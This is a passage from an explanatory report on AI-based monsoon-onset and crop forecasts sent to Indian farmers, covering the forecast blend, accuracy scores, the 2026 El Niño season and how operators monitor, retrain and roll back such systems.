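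The main argument against withholding advice is that people may misread silence. Residents who usually get a warning before a flood will probably assume they are safe if none comes. Aitken and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the forecaster decides whether to send a forecast before seeing it. A system that goes silent only on flagged inputs breaks that assumption, because its silence then signals unusual conditions, though only to people who know the rule. The agency should therefore announce that it is withholding advice and explain why, since a message such as "This season may be hotter than any we have on record, and our usual advice does not apply" is useful to the people who receive it.

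### India's monsoon-onset messages

The largest test so far of learned forecasts as farm advice is in India. Much of the country's farmland has no irrigation, so farmers wait for the monsoon before sowing, but weeks of drought can follow early rain. Arun Shanker, a scientist at India's Central Research Institute for Dryland Agriculture, says in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that seedlings can die after a mistaken early forecast, forcing farmers to sow again with part of the season lost.

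In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages with the chances that lasting rain would begin locally in the coming weeks. Onset meant the first five-day wet spell of normal strength not followed by a ten-day dry spell within 30 days. The forecasts included only dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala, in the far south, because farmers said they did not regard April or May rain as monsoon.

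#### How the blend works

The forecasts combined two AI weather models with historical rainfall. AIFS, from ECMWF, learned entirely from data, while Google's NeuralGCM joins a physics-based core to neural networks. The historical part updates climatology with something every farmer knows, which is whether the rains have started:

P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week) / P(onset after today)

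In one region at about 18°N, ordinary climatology gives a 9 per cent chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by 26 June, the chance rises to 42 per cent, which implies that ordinary climatology put only about a fifth of the probability after that date. Aitken and colleagues call this updated climatology the evolving-expectations model.

The blend is a regression that estimates the probability of onset in each of the next four weeks and at any later date. Its inputs are the updated historical probabilities and, for each week, the wettest five days and driest ten days that each AI model predicts. Fitting the regression to past seasons sets the weight of each input at each lead time. The historical probabilities also help account for dry spells that the AI models cannot predict. Confirming an onset 15 days ahead would require a 45-day rainfall forecast,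 so the blend instead gives a predicted wet spell less weight early in the season, when a dry spell often follows.

For 2000–2024, the blend beat every fixed-weight average of its components, even when Aitken and colleagues chose the weights after seeing the outcomes. At a lead time of one week, its Brier score was about 15 per cent better than that of the evolving-expectations model. The advantage shrank with lead time but persisted up to four weeks ahead, or three weeks for the 1965–1978 seasons. NeuralGCM alone did not meet the rule for sending forecasts at longer lead times, even with corrected probabilities.

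#### Why the messages gave probabilities

Farmers have different cost-loss ratios. Suppose the hardier maize variety lowers one farmer's yield by 0.5 t/ha and another's by 1.5 t/ha, but saves each of them 2 t/ha when the crop would otherwise fail. The first should plant it when the chance of failure exceeds 25 per cent, and the second only when it exceeds 75 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent lets both choose correctly, whereas any single instruction would be wrong for one of them. Aitken and colleagues prove more generally that if the probabilities are calibrated (events given a 60 per cent chance occur 60 per cent of the time), no farmer is worse off on average for receiving them instead of a yes-or-no forecast derived from them.

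The proof is limited in a changing climate because calibration on past seasons does not guarantee calibration in a season unlike any of them. Farmers must also understand the message. Aitken and colleagues note that understanding varies with wording, which is why the project tested its texts in focus groups. The theory also assumes that one farmer's choice does not affect another's harvest or income. It therefore applies less well to a flood evacuation, where thousands of people share the same roads and a clear instruction may be safer.

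### The claims for 2025 and the published scores

In *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, a post on Google's blog, Graham and Hoyer (2025) write that the blend accurately predicted the monsoon's onset up to a month ahead. The 2025 monsoon was hard to predict because it reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks.

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, scored the two AI models separately against rain gauges in India's core monsoon zone. They counted any predicted dates that were more than three days wrong, or five days at the longer lead times, as false alarms.

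| 2025 season | Climatology | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6.0 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| Missed onsets, 1–15 days ahead | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| False alarms, 1–15 days ahead | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6.0 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| Missed onsets, 16–30 days ahead | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |
| False alarms, 16–30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |

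Both models were far better than climatology up to 15 days ahead. Beyond that, AIFS was worse than climatology on all three measures, and NeuralGCM was modestly better on two. Farmers received the blend, whose Brier score for the season was about 20 per cent better than ordinary climatology's across all lead times and also beat the evolving-expectations model's. The scores therefore support the claim that the forecasts gave useful information several weeks ahead, but most of the accuracy was in the first two weeks.

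In a longer benchmark with similar results, Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model on past seasons, using gauge records that begin in 1901. Most models beat climatology up to 15 days ahead and roughly matched it at 16–30 days. The team needed long records because the AI models had trained on most years since 1979 and each place has only one onset a year. Gauge records from 1965–1978 added 14 seasons that most of the models had not trained on. Before correction, the forecast probabilities were generally overconfident. Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, found the same overconfidence at high probabilities for false onsets, the early wet spells that end in drought.

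These scores come from the team that designed the forecasts, but others can check them because the team uploaded its 2025 forecasts to a public archive as it produced them and scored them against the official gauges. The scores leave out some cases in which the service reached farmers too late. Of the 28 grid cells that received messages, seven had their onset before the first message went out, and five more got a single message one to three days after onset. Aitken and colleagues excluded these late forecasts because they are little help in judging the predictor.

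The economic claims have weaker support. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs the forecasting initiative, said in a University of Chicago announcement that the programme probably generated more than $100 for farmers per dollar spent. Surveys of what farmers did with the messages had not yet been carried out. Graham and Hoyer write that advance forecasts almost doubled farmers' annual income, citing a University of Chicago study that they do not name.

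Aitken and colleagues argue that incomes from one season cannot show whether advice was good. If a forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of flooding and no flood comes, farmers who sensibly took precautions earn less than neighbours who took none. They recommend counting how many farmers change a decision. That measure is valid only if the forecasts are calibrated and include what farmers already know. If the maize advisory's k-NN system persuaded farmers to give up the hardier variety before a 35 °C season, every changed decision would leave a farmer worse off.

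### The block-level system and the El Niño season of 2026

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department (IMD) launched its own AI-based monsoon onset forecasts for 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts). Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reports that the system issues probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead and has a "model error of four days". Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level* describes how the system combines AI models with extended-range and statistical forecasts, and how farmers receive the results by app, text message and local advisers.

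The four-day figure is the government's own and is hard to interpret without a lead time. In the 2025 scores, AIFS had an average error of 2.3 days for onsets up to 15 days ahead and 6.8 days for later ones. Blocks are also much smaller than the 2° by 2° latitude-longitude cells in the 2025 programme, and rain can start on quite different dates within one cell.

The system's first season was an El Niño year. On 15 May, IMD forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, give or take four days, but it arrived on 4 June. Kumari (2026), in *Monsoon 2026 Ends 13% Below Normal, Fourth-Lowest Since 2001*, reports that this was only the second miss in the 22 seasons since these forecasts began in 2005. The other miss, in 2015, was also in an El Niño year. In 2026 the rains then ran seven to ten days late across Maharashtra, Gujarat, Madhya Pradesh, Chhattisgarh and Odisha, and central India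 received half its normal rainfall in June.

Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, argue that if a forecast can be nine days wrong for a whole coastline, the error for a single field can be larger. The warning is reasonable, but the Kerala date is a separate forecast and a poor guide to onset elsewhere in India, so we can't judge the block-level forecasts by its error. That would require comparing each block's weekly probabilities with local gauges. The Chicago team also planned to archive its blended forecasts for 2026, which would allow a second comparison.

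In May, IMD predicted that total rainfall for the season would be 90 per cent of the long-period average. The season ended at about 87 per cent, within the stated error of 4 points. Financial Express' *Weakest monsoon in a decade ends with 12.6% rain deficit* (2026) notes that the forecast fell in the "below normal" category and the outcome in the worse "deficient" one. IMD had also published probabilities, which Saha and colleagues report as 60 per cent for a deficient season and 84 per cent for below normal or worse. A farmer who saw only the forecast category would not have known that IMD considered a deficient season the most likely outcome.

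A national forecast can be good even when conditions in some regions fall outside the historical record. According to Business Standard's *2026 monsoon ends with nearly 13% rain deficit, worst since 2015* (2026), east and northeast India had their lowest seasonal rainfall since 1901, while the core monsoon zone received 94 per cent of its average.

So far, only the operator's impressions of another AI advisory, the drought app SukhaRakshak AI, have been published. Giriraj Amarnath, whose institute developed the app, described in Down To Earth a visit to farmers in Maharashtra during the late monsoon of 2026. One farmer planned to replace soybean with cotton because the app had flagged a two-month dry spell. Central India as a whole then had 133 per cent of its normal rain in July, but parts of Maharashtra had long dry spells during the season, so only local rainfall data could show whether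 he was right to switch.

### What is known about these forecasts outside the record

The successful forecast of the 2025 monsoon pause is encouraging evidence that the AI models can predict an unusual season. But the same pause delayed the rains in many cells at once, so the correct forecasts for those cells count as roughly one independent success.

AIFS does not use sea surface temperatures, and Masiwal and colleagues ran NeuralGCM with long-run averages because current values were not available in real time. An El Niño can therefore affect the forecasts mainly through the state of the atmosphere on the starting day. Masiwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models represent the influence of distant oceans poorly or not at all. A check on the models' inputs alone could miss a record El Niño, so an operator should also check Pacific temperatures.

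Past El Niño seasons provide a small, natural hold-out test. According to IANS's *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon* (2026), a minister told parliament there had been 16 such years since 1950, seven of them with below-normal rainfall. Aitken and colleagues plot their scores year by year from 2000, so readers can compare the El Niño years with the rest.

A weakness of the evolving-expectations model is that, once the rains are later than any onset on record, each further dry day raises its estimated chance that they will start within a week. This happens because the model places a small normal curve over each past onset date and adds the curves together. Suppose each curve has a standard deviation of 4 days and one past onset was much later than all the others. If the rains have not come by that date, the model gives a 92 per cent chance that they will start within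 a week. If there is still no rain eight days later, the chance rises to 99.6 per cent. The blend limits this input to 99 per cent and can correct it with the AI rainfall forecasts, but operators should watch for this problem in a very late season.

The team withheld forecasts from areas where dry spells often follow the first rains and from those where onset dates vary widely within a cell. This rule protects farmers in difficult regions, but protecting those in a normally predictable region during an abnormal season requires a check on each input.

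Fallback plans also need to be kept up to date. India has a contingency plan for each district that sets out what to plant if the monsoon fails. Shagun (2026), in *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact*, reports that these plans were a decade old when the El Niño arrived and that the government was rushing to update them in June, when farmers were already waiting to sow.

### Monitoring the inputs

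An operator can count flags from the first day of use. If the flag threshold lets 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, the system will flag about 5 in every 100 inputs in an unchanged climate. If the inputs were independent, 11 or more flags per 100 would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring districts share weather, so their inputs are not independent, and the operator should set the alarm level from how flags clustered in past seasons.

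A change of data source can alter a predictor's inputs even when the climate is stable. Masiwal and colleagues tested NeuralGCM on reconstructed past weather, but the live forecasts of 2025 had to start from a different dataset that lacked two cloud variables and some of the required pressure levels. The team estimated the missing values and found broadly similar forecasts, though some scores differed. Operators should run this kind of comparison before every change of data source, because the effects can be mistaken for a change in climate.

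### Waiting for the outcomes

The people running the maize advisory cannot detect a changed relation until the harvest. Monsoon forecasters wait less, but they still need 30 days to confirm that no dry spell followed the rain, and by then most farmers have sown.

One outcome a year is too few to detect a problem quickly. Suppose the agency accepts wrong advice in 10 per cent of cases and raises an alarm at five or more errors in 20. If the true rate has risen to 30 per cent, the alarm will sound 76 per cent of the time, but for a single district collecting 20 outcomes takes 20 years. Pooling districts helps less than it seems. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, n districts are worth

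n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Twenty districts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9.

Crop advice can remove the evidence needed to check it, as avalanche warnings can when they keep skiers off a slope. If every farmer plants the recommended hardier variety, no one can see how the ordinary one would have yielded, so each district needs a few comparison plots where the ordinary variety is still grown.

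For every flagged case, the agency should log the original inputs, the model version, the dissimilarity index, the advice and the outcome. It should also log the predictions from both the main predictor and the fallback, whichever one it used, so that after several seasons it can check whether switching to the fallback helped. A dated public archive, like the one for the 2025 monsoon forecasts, also prevents anyone from revising the forecasts after the event.

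### Retraining and rollback

Adding new outcomes to the archive does not immediately repair a predictor. Suppose the maize agency adds the first 35 °C season, with its yield of 4.0 t/ha, and another 35 °C season follows. One of the five nearest neighbours is now a failed season, so k-NN gives a 20 per cent chance of failure, still below the 25 per cent at which the hardier variety is worth planting. The advice changes only after a second failure. If the system uses the average yield instead, it predicts 6.11 t/ha after one such season, 5.54 after two and 4.99 after three, so the prediction falls below 5 t/ha only after three failed harvests. Retraining therefore has to include a review of the predictor, and the new version should pass the same acceptance rule as the old one.

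If an update introduces a fault, the right response is to roll back to the previous version. Rolling back does not help with a record-breaking season, because the previous version was not trained on one either. Running the old and new versions side by side for a season makes faults easier to find, since the two should mostly agree on familiar inputs.

| Signal | When the operator sees it | Response |
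|---|---|---|
| Missing values or a changed data source | The same day | Repair the input; use the fallback until then |
| More flags than past seasons can explain | Within the season | Use the fallback for flagged inputs; begin field trials in those conditions |
| A new version gives different advice on familiar inputs without a known reason | While both versions run | Roll back |
| More wrong advice than the agency accepts | After harvest | Use the fallback for the affected conditions; look for a missing covariate, then retrain |

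The agency should name the person who may switch the system off, and that person should not need anyone's permission during the sowing weeks.

### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose 1,000 villages each have a 10 per cent chance of receiving wrong advice in a given year. If the errors are independent, about 100 villages receive wrong advice each year, rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. If all the villages depend on one model that is either right or wrong for everyone, all 1,000 receive wrong advice in one year out of ten on average, and none do in the other nine. The average number per year is the same, but a failure of the shared model can exhaust a region's seed stocks and grain reserves in one season.

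Real systems fall between these extremes, though a single forecast for 38 million farmers is closer to the second. Using several AI models helps only if they fail on different occasions, and in the tests on record-breaking weather they tended to fail together. Correct advice can also cause shortages if every farmer tries to buy the same seed in the same week. An agency that issues one forecast to a whole region should plan its seed supplies and reserves for a year when that forecast is wrong everywhere.
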